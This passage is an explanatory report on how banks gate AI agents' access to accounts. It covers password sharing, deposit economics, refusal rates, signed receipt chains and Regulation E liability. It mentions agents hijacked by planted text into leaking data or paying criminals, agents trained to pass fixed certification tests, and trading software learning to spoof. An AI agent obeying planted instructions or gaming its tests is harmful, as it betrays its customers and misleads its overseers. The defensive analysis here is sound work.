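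These clauses may not hold in every dispute, because federal rules on electronic transfers, chiefly Regulation E, also protect customers. They also mostly concern money. A customer can at least contest a payment that an agent sends to the wrong person, but if the agent leaks three months of her records, there is no transaction to reverse.

### The banks' case

An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank can't limit it to reading data or keep a separate record of what it did. According to National Law Review, sharing credentials this way also defeats multi-factor authentication, the extra code or fingerprint meant to prove the customer is present.

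Password sharing also makes fraud easier. National Law Review reports that criminals already run phishing campaigns with fake agents, and a customer who is used to giving her password to software will find it harder to spot them. Genuine agents are a risk too, since planted text still occasionally hijacks even the best models. Dimon warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents.

Someone also has to pay for mistakes. In 2019, when banks were fighting apps over the same practice, they argued that the apps would be liable for a breach but might not have the cash to compensate victims, according to Bloomberg. That worry is stronger for an agent built by a start-up or by the customer herself. The Paypers reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an autonomous system.

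Most of these banks still let approved services read data, which supports their explanation. A bank that simply wanted to keep agents away from its customers would have blocked those services too. The lack of confirmed losses is only weak evidence against the banks' explanation, because Muse had been available for just a few weeks when the blocks began.

### The deposit argument

Critics suspect the banks are protecting cheap deposits. The average US checking account pays about 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. Most people leave their money where it is because moving it is tedious. An agent could move spare cash into a higher-paying account every night.

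JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, about 16% of their liabilities. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that paying 3% on those balances would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings, as The Paypers reports.

The estimate is an upper bound on a particular scenario, for several reasons:

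- It assumes that every dollar moves or has to earn 3%. If a quarter of the money did, the cost would be about $12 billion.
- The $1.6 trillion probably includes the working balances of businesses, which household assistants would not touch.
- Customers need some money in their checking accounts to pay bills, however clever the agent.
- If "earnings" means profit after tax, the comparison overstates the damage, because higher interest costs would also reduce the banks' tax bills.

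The $47 billion figure also covers three banks, although National Law Review gives it as the potential cost to "banks" in general. Slok's wider concern is that agents could erode the cheap funding that banks use to make loans. That is a reasonable worry about the financial system, but most of the $47 billion would go to depositors.

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool for sweeping cash, Smart Cash, while it keeps outside agents from doing the same job. This helps the critics' case. Schwab is likewise rolling out an in-house assistant, Charley. A bank can have a good security reason to favor its own software, which it can inspect and switch off, but the effect on a competitor is the same whatever the reason.

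David Sacks, a technology investor, accepted part of the banks' argument. In remarks quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he says that most of the activity Axios described was customers sharing passwords, which may break a bank's terms but is "in no way" a cyberattack. He thinks read-only access is a sensible interim step, and that full access with a customer's password belongs in a different risk category. He wants banks to support agents that customers direct, and points to American Express, an authorised connection inside Muse whose access customers can grant, limit and revoke.

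The deposit motive does not explain every decision to block agents. Amazon has blocked Muse and sent enforcement demands to Perplexity over its browser agent, and Delta and Yelp have also shut agents out. None of these companies depends on cheap checking balances to fund loans. They may want to keep their direct relationship with customers, and banks could share that motive.

Read-only access can also threaten deposits. If an agent notices that a customer keeps $8,000 more in her checking account than she ever uses, it can tell her that the money earns $8 a year at 0.1% and would earn $264 at 3.3%. She can then transfer it herself in a few minutes. Banks that wanted above all to prevent this would have to stop agents from reading accounts. Most have not, which suggests that security and liability explain a good deal of their restrictions on agents. That explanation would be harder to believe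 if banks kept blocking an agent whose operator had supplied every proof they asked for, while their own agents did the same work.

### Signals and levels of access

Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would signal to a company that a personal AI agent is acting for a customer. An agent that used Poppy might meet Chase's labelling requirement. Like Web Bot Auth, it would identify only agents whose operators chose to use it. Operators would have more reason to use it if their agents got some benefit in return, such as a read-only session without extra checks.

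The fintech association FDATA proposes dividing access into three levels, called read, instruct and transact. In the budgeting example, the agent might read the transactions, instruct the bank to prepare a transfer that the customer then approves, or complete the transfer without her. The instruct level resembles what Bank of America wants, which is for a person to approve money leaving an account. Separate levels also let a bank require different evidence for each. A bank could let an agent read data once it passes a test for planted instructions, and settle the harder question of who pays for a mistaken transfer later.

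Banks could defend such conditions more easily if they agreed on them. The Financial Data Exchange, an industry body, maintains the technical standard that many US banks and aggregators use to share customer data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recognised it as a standard setter in January 2025. If the exchange added fields for governance evidence, an operator could prepare one set of proofs for many banks. Large banks and aggregators have the most staff to send to the exchange, though, so small operators could still end up with rules that suit larger firms.

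AI companies have also moved towards read-only tools. TechRadar reports that Google's Gemini has one that analyses spending through Google Wallet, and that Anthropic launched a similar tool in November. Customers who only want their spending explained may soon have little reason to give anyone their passwords.

### What reading costs in fees

Approved access can still be expensive. In 2025 JPMorgan told aggregators it would begin charging them for customer data. According to an internal memo seen by CNBC, the bank's systems received about 1.89 billion data requests in June of that year. Only 13% were triggered by something a customer had just done. The memo attributed most of the others to routine processes at the aggregators, including analysis of users' behaviour, product development and commercial data collection. Al Bayan's *«جيه بي مورغان» يتهم شركات التكنولوجيا المالية بالضغط على أنظمته*,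 which summarises CNBC's report, says Plaid made more than half of the requests and could have to pay as much as $300 million a year.

JPMorganChase and Plaid (2025) announced in September that they had extended their data agreement. CNBC reported in November 2025 that the bank had signed updated contracts with the aggregators that make more than 95% of the data requests it receives, at lower prices than it had first proposed.

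The first proposal allows a rough estimate of an agent's data fees. Half of 1.89 billion requests a month is about 11.3 billion a year, so $300 million would be at most about 2.6 cents per request if volumes stayed at June's level. An agent that made 120 calls to answer one question about a budget would then cost up to $3.20 in data fees, while a fixed app that fetched the same transactions in two calls would cost about 5 cents. Plaid's actual contract may not charge by the request, and the final price was lower. But any price per call would push operators to limit their agents' calls, which could also help privacy by reducing how much data the agents read.

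Agents also complicate the bank's 13% figure. If a customer asks an agent a question at noon and the agent is still fetching data at midnight, the bank could count the midnight calls as a response to her request or as background traffic. That choice might decide who pays.

### What earlier consent rules cost

Under the UK's original rules, a customer who shared account data with an app had to return to her bank every 90 days and prove her identity again. App operators complained that they lost many customers at each renewal. In November 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, announced that it would drop this requirement. Since 2022 the operator has instead asked the customer in its own app whether she still agrees to share her data. The EU kept renewal at the bank but extended the interval from 90 to 180 days in July 2023.

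The operators had an interest in reporting large losses, and some customers who lapse have simply stopped wanting the service. But even a modest loss compounds. If, hypothetically, 20% of customers dropped out at each renewal, an operator that started with 10,000 would have these left after a year:

| Renewal | Renewals in a year | Customers left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 90 days | 4 | 4,096 |
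| Every 180 days | 2 | 6,400 |
| Once a year | 1 | 8,000 |
| Never | 0 | 10,000 |

A single tap in the operator's app would presumably lose fewer people each time. At 5%, quarterly renewal would leave 8,145 customers.

Chase now lets customers choose how long their consent to share data lasts. Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes* tells users of a financial dashboard that they may see options of six months, one year or "always" when they connect a Chase account. This burdens the operator less than a fixed short limit. But "always" keeps data flowing to an app the customer has forgotten, and to whatever AI model the app adopts later. A bank that checks governance separately can allow longer consents, because the operator can renew its proof of governance without involving the customer.

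Australia's Consumer Data Right shows that a well-protected system may achieve little if few people use it. A 2024 review by Accenture for the Australian Banking Association estimated that the banking industry had spent about A$1.5 billion on the system since 2018, and found that 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. The association represents the banks that paid for the system, and it wanted the government to ease the burden. The low uptake has several possible causes, including a shortage of attractive apps, and nobody has isolated the effect of accreditation. Still, an operator deciding whether to seek accreditation would weigh the cost of the audit against the few customers it could expect.

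Surveys of people applying for financial products suggest the same thing, but they are weaker evidence. The identity company Signicat reported in 2022 that 68% of European consumers had abandoned a digital application during the previous year, up from 63% in 2020. That is the share of people who gave up at least once, not the share of applications abandoned. Signicat also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells software that shortens the process, and customers applying for an account have more to fill in than customers connecting an agent.

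Operators would bear most of the cost of a governance test, and small operators would pay more per customer. Suppose a laboratory charges $20,000 to test an agent against planted instructions, and an operator needs four tests a year, or $80,000 in total, because it changes its AI model often. That comes to 8 cents per customer for an operator with a million customers and $40 for one with 2,000. The small operator might keep an old model longer to avoid another test, even if the new one resists attacks better. A bank could reduce the cost by accepting a short retest after a model update, or by letting small operators use a shared agent that has already been tested.

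### Wrongful refusals

No bank has published how often its gate refuses legitimate agents. To see why that rate matters, suppose 100,000 agent sessions reach a gate and 0.5% of them are harmful, for instance because planted text has hijacked the agent or the operator plans to sell the data. The gate refuses 95% of the harmful sessions and 3% of the legitimate ones.

| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
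| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 475 | 2,985 | 3,460 |
| Admitted | 25 | 96,515 | 96,540 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 3,460 refusals (about 14%) are correct, so the gate refuses more than six legitimate sessions for each harmful one it stops. That can still be worthwhile if a harmful session does far more damage than a wrongful refusal, as a leak of bank records might. A wrongful refusal may be only a nuisance when an agent is checking whether a salary has arrived, but it could cost a customer a fee when the agent is helping her avoid an overdraft that evening.

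Catching more of the harmful sessions would hardly change the share of refusals that are correct, which would be only about 14% even if the gate stopped all 500. Cutting the wrongful refusal rate from 3% to 0.5% would raise that share to about 49%. The share also depends heavily on how common harm is. If only 0.05% of sessions were harmful, it would be below 2%.

Asking for missing evidence helps more than refusing outright. If four in five wrongly refused sessions could supply it on a second attempt, and no harmful session could, 597 legitimate sessions would still be refused and about 44% of final refusals would be correct. The assumption about harmful sessions is optimistic, because a dishonest operator may have valid paperwork.

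An average refusal rate of 3% can also include much higher rates for some operators. When the operator of "payday" switched to an untested model, the gate refused all of its customers at once, while customers of other agents were unaffected. If that operator accounted for 3% of all sessions, the bank's monthly figures would look the same as if 3% of sessions had failed at random. The bank should therefore count refusals by operator and by reason. Its incentive to do so is weak, because wrongful refusals mostly harm customers and operators, while the bank gets the blame for a leak.

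### Back to the password

A customer whose agent fails the gate can give it her password instead. If many customers do this, a strict gate moves them from limited, revocable access to password access, the most dangerous kind.

In the 2019 dispute, JPMorgan, Capital One and other banks pushed apps off customers' passwords and onto APIs, which limited how much data the apps could take and how often. The founder of Cushion, a start-up that disputed fees, told Bloomberg that companies with sophisticated technology would have "no problem" getting past a block, but Plaid and many others moved to the banks' APIs in the following years. The APIs could replace passwords for reading data, which is most of what budgeting apps need, but they were less useful to apps that had to act on the account.

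The same split appears in 2026. JPMorgan customers have no approved way to let an outside agent pay their bills, so they may be tempted to share their logins. They can, however, connect an agent through an aggregator to have their spending explained. If the bank added a demanding governance test to that connection, customers who only want their spending explained would also have a reason to share their logins.

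Suppose a third of the 2,985 wrongly refused sessions return through the bank's website with a password. Those 995 sessions have access to the whole account. If 0.5% of them are harmful, the same rate as for all sessions, the bank faces about five new harmful sessions, compared with the 475 the gate stopped. On these numbers the gate still does more good than harm, unless each password session is about a hundred times as dangerous as one through the gate.

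The larger leak would come from the harmful sessions, because a dishonest operator that fails the gate can ask its customers for their passwords. If half of the 475 got in that way, the gate would have stopped only about 238, and the others would have gained wider access than they first asked for. A bank with a strict gate on the approved route should therefore also block password logins and make sure the approved route covers what customers reasonably want. It can check whether its gate causes the problem by counting the customers whose accounts show signs of an automated login within a day of their agent being refused.

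## Records, liability and supervision

A gate must record every decision for the bank to count wrongful refusals or notice when refused customers come back using a password. These records also matter when a customer complains that an agent read too much, or a regulator asks why the bank gave the agent access. A gate can issue a signed receipt for each decision, listing the request, the evidence behind it and the outcome.

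### What a receipt contains

Erik P proposes fields for such receipts in *Response to Consultation*, which he submitted as an individual to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the body that coordinates financial regulators internationally. The fields include the time, the agent, the checkpoint that decided, the rules it applied, the credential and a hash of the request's details. They leave out the model's internal reasoning.

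A bank's receipt for the budgeting agent's read on 7 October would need more, because the bank relied on outside evidence. With invented values, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "receipt_id": 418,
  "decided_at": "2026-10-07T09:00:02Z",
  "customer": "cust-83f1",
  "consent_id": "consent-2207",
  "operator": "budgetco",
  "agent": "https://budgetco.example/agents/payday",
  "declared_configuration": "3be1...a07",
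  "intent_id": "int-5c90",
  "request": {
    "operation": "read_transactions",
    "account": "acct-k7x2",
    "from": "2026-07-03",
    "to": "2026-09-30",
    "stated_purpose": "budgeting"
  },
  "evidence": [
    { "attester": "regulator.example",
      "fact": "registration_current", "statement_hash": "a41c...9d" },
    { "attester": "incidents.example",
      "fact": "no_open_incident", "statement_hash": "07be...52" },
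    { "attester": "lab-a.example",
      "fact": "injection_test_passed", "statement_hash": "c9f0...3b" }
  ],
  "policy": "read-account-transactions/7",
  "decision": "release",
  "fields_released": "detail",
  "previous_receipt_hash": "5d27...e1",
  "signature": "(the bank's signature over the fields above)"
}
```

The field is called `declared_configuration` because the operator's statement is the bank's only evidence of the configuration. The `policy` field includes a version number because the bank will change its rules, and an auditor who reruns the decision in two years will need the rules of 7 October 2026. The bank must also keep version 7 of the policy, the three statements and the attesters' public keys, because the hashes in the receipt prove only that the copies the bank produces later are the ones it relied on.

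The receipt leaves out the transactions, since a log that contained them would be another copy of the customer's financial history. It also identifies the account by a random label rather than a hash of the account number, because UK account numbers have eight digits and a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities to find the match.

A compliance gate should issue receipts for refusals too. When "payday" came back a week later in an untested configuration, the receipt would have given the reason `configuration_not_tested`. Erik P argues that records of refusals help to detect hijacked agents. The records also give an operator something specific to dispute.

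### How later changes become visible

Each receipt contains a hash of the one before it, so the receipts form a chain. Suppose the log holds receipts 418, 419 and 420, and an employee wants to hide that the bank released the payees' names:

1. He changes "detail" to "basic" in receipt 418, which changes that receipt's hash.
2. Receipt 419 still contains the old hash, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch.
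3. He corrects the hash in receipt 419. That changes the hash of 419, and receipt 420 no longer matches.

Anyone who alters a receipt has to rewrite and re-sign every later one to hide the change. An employee who controls the bank's signing key could do this with a short program, so the chain alone does not protect against the bank itself. The usual remedy is to send the newest hash every night to an outsider, such as the bank's auditor. The hash is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about any customer, but it lets the auditor detect changes to earlier receipts. It also lets the auditor detect the deletion of the most recent receipts, which the chain alone would miss.

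A chain cannot reveal a decision that the bank never recorded, and operators' logs have the same weakness. The bank can reduce the problem by sending each receipt to the operator, which could then produce a receipt that is missing from the bank's log.

### The verifiability gap

The receipt includes the purpose the operator declared, but it doesn't show why the agent asked for the data. The agent may have needed the transactions to answer the customer's question, or it may have been following instructions planted in text it read. The operator could save the model's explanation, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did.

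Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, studies this problem for financial firms that let AI systems make decisions. He defines a "verifiability gap" for each decision:

gap = max(0, evidence required − evidence kept)

The evidence required grows as the agent's authority increases from assisting a person to recommending, acting with approval, and acting alone. This evidence consists of a faithful explanation of why the system acted and the means to reproduce how it acted. Han scores an explanation by multiplying the share of important steps it covers by how faithfully it reflects them, so keeping more records cannot raise the score if faithfulness is zero.

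Han also proves that a firm's records must hold at least as much information as the outcome leaves open. The bank's policy for the budgeting agent tests four yes-or-no facts, which have 16 possible combinations, and only one of them leads to a full release. If the bank recorded only "not released in full", 15 combinations would remain possible. If they were equally likely, the log would be missing log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits of information. Recording the four results takes four bits and supplies the missing information for that decision. Han notes that the records must contain the right bits as well as enough of them.

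Four studies show how firms lose the ability to reproduce decisions:

- **A supplier updates its model.** Han gave 32 invented cases about credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios to four successive releases of Claude Opus. The second release matched the first on every case. The third and fourth each matched it on about 29 of 32, and they did not differ on the same cases.
- **The firm rearranges its agents.** One agent and a ten-agent arrangement used the same model and settings. Each repeated its own decisions perfectly, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of 32 cases.
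- **The firm refreshes an ordinary scoring formula.** Han refitted a simple credit model on more data and applied both versions to 1,937 real applications. Overall accuracy barely changed, but 23 decisions did. One applicant's estimated risk moved from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which turned a denial into a referral. Han could reproduce the denial only with the old version.
- **The system stops deciding.** One small model gave identical answers every time it ran, a perfect score for reproducibility. It had approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the older credit model denied.

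The samples are small and most of the agent experiments used small models, so the percentages would not carry over to a bank. Han does not measure how faithful any explanation was. The studies also concern financial decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or make a trade, not access to data. Han's scheme puts retrieving credit data at the lowest level of authority, which makes sense when the harm comes from a bad decision. But when an agent reads private records, the release itself can cause harm, so a bank should keep full evidence even for an agent that only assists.

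The gate's decisions are fairly easy to reproduce because its rules are fixed and the bank holds everything they depend on. The agent's choices are harder to reproduce. If the operator switches models on 14 October, nobody may be able to rerun the agent that requested data on 7 October, particularly if another company hosted the old model. The gate would have the same problem if it used a language model to judge the purpose of requests. Han concludes that a firm should renew an agent's authority whenever its model, arrangement or retained evidence changes. The bank's gate did roughly this when it required a new test.

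### Which action the record refers to

The budgeting agent could read the same transactions through the bank's API, a tool server or an aggregator, and the text of the three requests would look quite different. If the customer's approval or the bank's receipt refers only to the text of one request, a later check may treat the same read as a new action, or miss an important difference between two requests.

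Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes translating every request into a standard description first. The description covers the operation, its risk category, the systems it touches, its target and whether anyone can reverse it. Software then writes selected fields in a fixed order and computes a hash:

fingerprint = hash(selected fields, in fixed order)

Approvals, policy decisions and receipts all refer to the fingerprint instead of the original text.

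For account data, a bank would want an action's fingerprint to include the account, the dates, the level of detail and the recipient. Without the dates, an approval for 90 days of transactions would have the same fingerprint as one for five years. If the fingerprint included the exact time of each call, every repeat would look like a new action, and the customer might be prompted again each time.

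Wang tested the method on 96 scenarios, each expressed in four technical settings. It scored perfectly on all nine measures. A rule that matched the literal text of a request scored zero on seven of them, and a rule that looked mainly at the first word scored zero on six. The comparison is weak because some measures check receipts, which simple text rules do not produce. Several measures use a dozen cases or fewer. Wang also wrote the test set and has not published the full software. Most of the published examples concern software deployment, infrastructure or payments, so they give little evidence of how the method handles reads of bank records. Wang presents the scores as a check on a sample and does not claim they hold everywhere.

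### Who answers when an agent reads too much

A good record helps to identify the party at fault. The table shows which party would probably be held responsible first under ordinary contract and privacy law, though more than one could share the blame.

| What went wrong | Who answers first | Records that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank returned data outside the consent | Bank | Consent record and receipt |
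| The aggregator asked for more than the operator had requested | Aggregator | The request on its way in and on its way out |
| The agent stayed within the consent but read more than the task needed | Operator | The customer's instruction and the agent's calls |
| The agent leaked the data after release | Operator | The operator's logs and an outside record of what left its systems |
| The lab passed an agent that it had not properly tested | Lab, probably to whoever hired it | Test results and the tested configuration |
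| The customer's own agent, on her own laptop, leaked the data | Customer | The bank's receipt, showing that the bank kept to her consent |

The hardest disputes to resolve are those between a customer and the operator of an agent that exceeded its authority. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that US statutes do not settle them. Courts would apply general principles case by case, looking at what the customer said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The firm gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the customer set, but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. An agent that reads two years of transactions to explain one bad month raises the same question of whether it exceeded its authority.

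The bank's receipt would show what such an agent read but not what the customer had asked for. Goodwin advises operators to store what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and warns that a checkbox or voice prompt is not enough. If the operator filed that record under the same intent identifier as the bank's receipt, an investigator could match the two.

Even a customer who can prove a leak may struggle to get compensation, because a leaked list of transactions seldom causes a loss that a court can measure. The US credit reporting law addresses this problem by providing fixed damages for wilful violations. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers account records, gives customers no right to sue.

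### When money moves: Regulation E

US law is much more definite about transfers. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts but does not apply to reading account data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau notes in its official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, that using a card at a teller's terminal only to learn a balance is not an electronic fund transfer.

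Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* reproduces the test for an unauthorised transfer, which has three parts:

1. Someone other than the customer initiated the transfer.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The customer received no benefit.

The main exception applies when the customer gave the person who made the transfer the "access device", which the CFPB defines as a card, code or other means of access to the account, so a password counts. If she gives her password to a relative who then spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. If a criminal obtains the password from her by fraud or robbery, the transfer is unauthorised.

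Applied to agents, the test gives these probable results:

| What happened | Probable result |
| --- | --- |
| The operator's agent, using her password, misreads her instruction and pays the wrong person | She cannot recover from the bank |
| She tells the bank to stop accepting the operator's transfers, and the agent makes another | Unauthorised |
| A criminal posing as an agent provider tricks her into giving him her password | Unauthorised |
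| A thief steals her password from the operator and uses it | Unauthorised, because she never gave it to the thief |
| Planted text makes a genuine agent pay a criminal | Unsettled |

In the last case, the bank would argue that the operator's software made the transfer with a password the customer supplied. The customer would argue that the criminal initiated it by fraud and that she gave him nothing. Her difficulty is that he never obtained the password and only steered the agent that had it.

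Regulation E also does not specify whether an AI agent counts as a "person." If a company runs the agent, the company can be the person she gave the password to. If she runs it on her own laptop, a bank could argue that she initiated the transfer herself, in which case the first part of the test would not be met.

A customer who is slow to report a lost or stolen card or code can lose much more money. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a Federal Reserve article, sets out the limits. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft is liable for at most $50. After that the limit is $500, until 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer. There is no limit on liability for later transfers if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented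 them.

Suppose a customer learns on Monday that someone has stolen her password. The thief takes $300 on Tuesday and $2,000 on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. She would lose at most $500. If an agent she had authorised sent the same $2,300 to the wrong person, she would lose all of it unless the operator or the recipient repaid her.

Lawyers disagree about what this means for banks. Goodwin regards disputes between customers and banks as largely settled in the banks' favour. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. The Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' trade body, is closer to Goodwin. Its *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) calls the rules' application to agents uncertain but says consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Goodwin's reading fits the text of the rules better when a firm runs the agent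 and simply gets something wrong. Banks are more exposed when a criminal uses planted text or a stolen password.

Many customers expect more protection than they have. In a survey reported in Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding*, 65% of US adults said they would hold the agent's company responsible for fraud.

### Why contract terms cannot remove the test

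The banks' new terms, which treat an agent's actions as the customer's own, cannot override these protections, because the Act forbids any agreement that waives a right it creates. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) adds that a contract containing such a waiver violates the Act. The Bureau's guidance also covers a nearly identical situation. Orrick (2021) reported that a bank cannot rely on a term that removes protection because the customer shared her account information with a third party. According to Benton, a bank also cannot hold her liable for more because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

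Regulation E already makes the customer bear most losses from an agent's honest mistakes, so a contract term that holds her responsible when an authorised agent exceeds its instructions largely repeats the rule. The term would conflict with the regulation if it also held her responsible for transfers by a thief who stole her login from an AI company.

A leak of read-only data can also lead to a transfer that the bank has to refund. If an agent exposes a customer's account and routing numbers, a criminal could use them to debit the account. The customer would owe nothing if she reported the debit within 60 days of the statement, and the bank would bear the loss unless it could recover the money from the criminal or, under a contract, from the operator. Banks therefore have a financial reason to ask about an operator's security even when its agent cannot move money. Receipts would help to narrow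 down which operators had read the account.

Regulation E usually does not cover aggregators and operators that only read data. In narrow circumstances, the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a firm as a "service provider" with its own duties if it gives customers an access device to move money from a bank with which it has no agreement.

The UK has no equivalent rule for agents yet. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might copy the existing rule for fraud in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Under that rule, the sending and receiving payment firms split the refund equally, up to £85,000. If the same rule covered agents, a £10,000 payment caused by text planted to mislead an agent would cost each firm £5,000 and the agent's developer nothing, unless a contract made the developer share the loss.

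### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors have so far asked firms to be accountable, limit agents' permissions and keep usable records. Their published positions do not require a gate like the bank's. The FSB has consulted on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. According to Erik P, the FSB acknowledges in its draft that people cannot realistically monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale, and it relies on testing, lists of permitted actions, human oversight and accountability after the event. He argues for automatic checks at the moment of action, like those a cash machine makes on the card, the account and the link between two banks before it pays out. He has a stake in this approach because he has applied for patents on consent checks and accountability for autonomous systems.

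In the US, federal banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk in 2026 but left generative and agentic AI outside its scope, as Han notes. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for payment disputes, found no CFPB rule on AI agents as of November. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents, but that companies should not use agents to escape blame and that audit trails show what really happened. At state level, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors has released a framework for examiners reviewing banks' AI, according to a September newsletter by Ballard Spahr. Such a framework can influence which records banks keep even if it creates no new legal duty.

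Elsewhere, regulators have mostly extended existing duties:

- **UK.** The Financial Conduct Authority relies on its general rules, including those that make named senior managers answer for their part of the business. It has not written separate rules for AI.
- **EU.** The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and will require firms that use them to keep logs for at least six months. A budgeting agent that only explains spending would probably fall outside that class. An executive at the identity company Signicat, quoted by Biometric Update, says European law also assumes that a human is in front of the screen, so a firm that cannot document the customer's intent may become liable.
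- **Singapore.** The Monetary Authority proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions in November 2025, and they cover AI agents. In January 2026 another government body published a voluntary framework for agents, which recommends limiting their access to tools and data and keeping people accountable for what they do.

The World Bank recommends short-lived permissions for a single task, plain consent screens and human confirmation for high-risk actions, according to Biometric Update. The record of each grant of authority should show who gave it, who received it, what it allows, how long it lasts and whether the recipient may pass it on. The ten-minute token meets the first recommendation. The UK consent record has no field for which agent will act or whether it may delegate, so the bank would have to record those separately.

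*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that supervisors run monitoring agents themselves. It divides oversight into four layers: controls beside each AI model, controls across each firm, monitors that regulators host, and independent auditors. The regulators' monitors would collect anonymised data from many firms and look for patterns that no single firm can see. For account data, a monitor might detect that an operator asks forty banks for far more history than its competitors do, although its requests to each bank look unremarkable.

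The proposal is a design, and the paper reports no test of it. Its example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders it does not intend to complete in order to move a price. In earlier simulations, including one by Byrd, trading software could learn to spoof, and researchers could train it not to. Anonymised data would also be less useful for supervising account access, because the supervisor needs to know which operator is responsible. Kurshan and colleagues would also let regulators send compulsory updates to firms' controls, so a faulty update could affect many firms at once. They recommend varied and redundant monitors partly to prevent one failure from disabling the whole system.

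### People who approve without reading

Many of these rules rely on human approval, and people often approve things they have not read. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. Almost everyone missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

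A bank's consent screen is much shorter than those documents, and customers may take it more seriously. But an agent can generate far more requests than a person sees when signing up for one service. An approval receipt proves that someone pressed the button, and a fingerprint or selfie proves who it was, but neither proves that the person understood the request.

The design of a warning affects whether people heed it. Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong tested web browsers' warnings about fraudulent sites on 60 people. When the warning interrupted what they were doing, 79% heeded it, but only one participant heeded one that did not interrupt them. Interruptions would probably become less effective if they were routine, so a bank could save them for unusual requests, such as those that involve a new recipient or cover a much longer period, and show the customer only what has changed.

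The gate should also work when the customer does not read the screen. Its fixed rules can still cap the period, refuse untested agents and withhold names. Approval then adds a further check, but the bank should be slow to cite it as proof that the customer accepted the risk. In Signicat's survey, 39% of European consumers said that giving final approval would make them more comfortable with an agent, but this does not show that they would catch a bad request.

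### Certifiers who depend on the firms they certify

If operators choose and pay the testing labs, a lab that fails too many agents will lose customers. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

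In a two-year experiment, researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most.

Banks could copy most of this. Operators would pay into a common fund, the fund would assign a lab, and a second lab would retest a random sample of agents. A lab has more discretion when testing an AI agent than when measuring smoke, because it can choose easy attacks without recording anything false. So the fund would also have to set the tests, or at least a minimum set that changes often enough to stop operators from training their agents to pass it.

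Each receipt names the lab whose statement the bank accepted, so a supervisor could also compare how often agents from different labs later caused incidents. It would take time to collect enough data for a useful comparison. If four of Lab A's 40 agents had incidents and one of Lab B's 40 did, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Power in a few hands

Gates could also give a few organisations control over everyone's access. If most banks accepted the same two labs, or paid the same aggregator to decide for them, an operator in a dispute with one of them could lose access to most of the market. US mortgage lending shows how dependent lenders can become on shared systems. Han examined 24.4 million applications from 2019 to 2023 in the six states that reported the most. Two systems, owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies, accounted for 78% to 90% of automated decisions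 each year. More than a third of the lenders sent over 99% of their automated decisions through a single provider.

These figures show dependence but not harm, and Han does not claim that the two systems failed or treated anyone unfairly. But with that much concentration, a rule change by one provider can affect thousands of lenders on the same day. Erik P warns that if private firms controlled the checks on consent and liability, the same risk would appear in the system everyone relies on for trust.

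If each bank invented its own scheme, a customer whose agent compares ten institutions would face ten setup processes, as Biometric Update points out. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, opened a working group on identity and trust for agents in July 2026 with the support of 54 governments. A common format for evidence would let banks keep their own policies, and any qualified lab could issue statements in it. Banks could still all choose the same lab, so a supervisor would need to monitor how many operators depend on each lab.

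An operator also needs somewhere to appeal a refusal. Its receipt would give the policy version, the missing fact and the reason for refusal, which is enough for an outsider to check whether the bank followed its own rules. To judge whether those rules were fair, the outsider would need receipts from many operators, including the bank's business partners, and from the bank's own agents.
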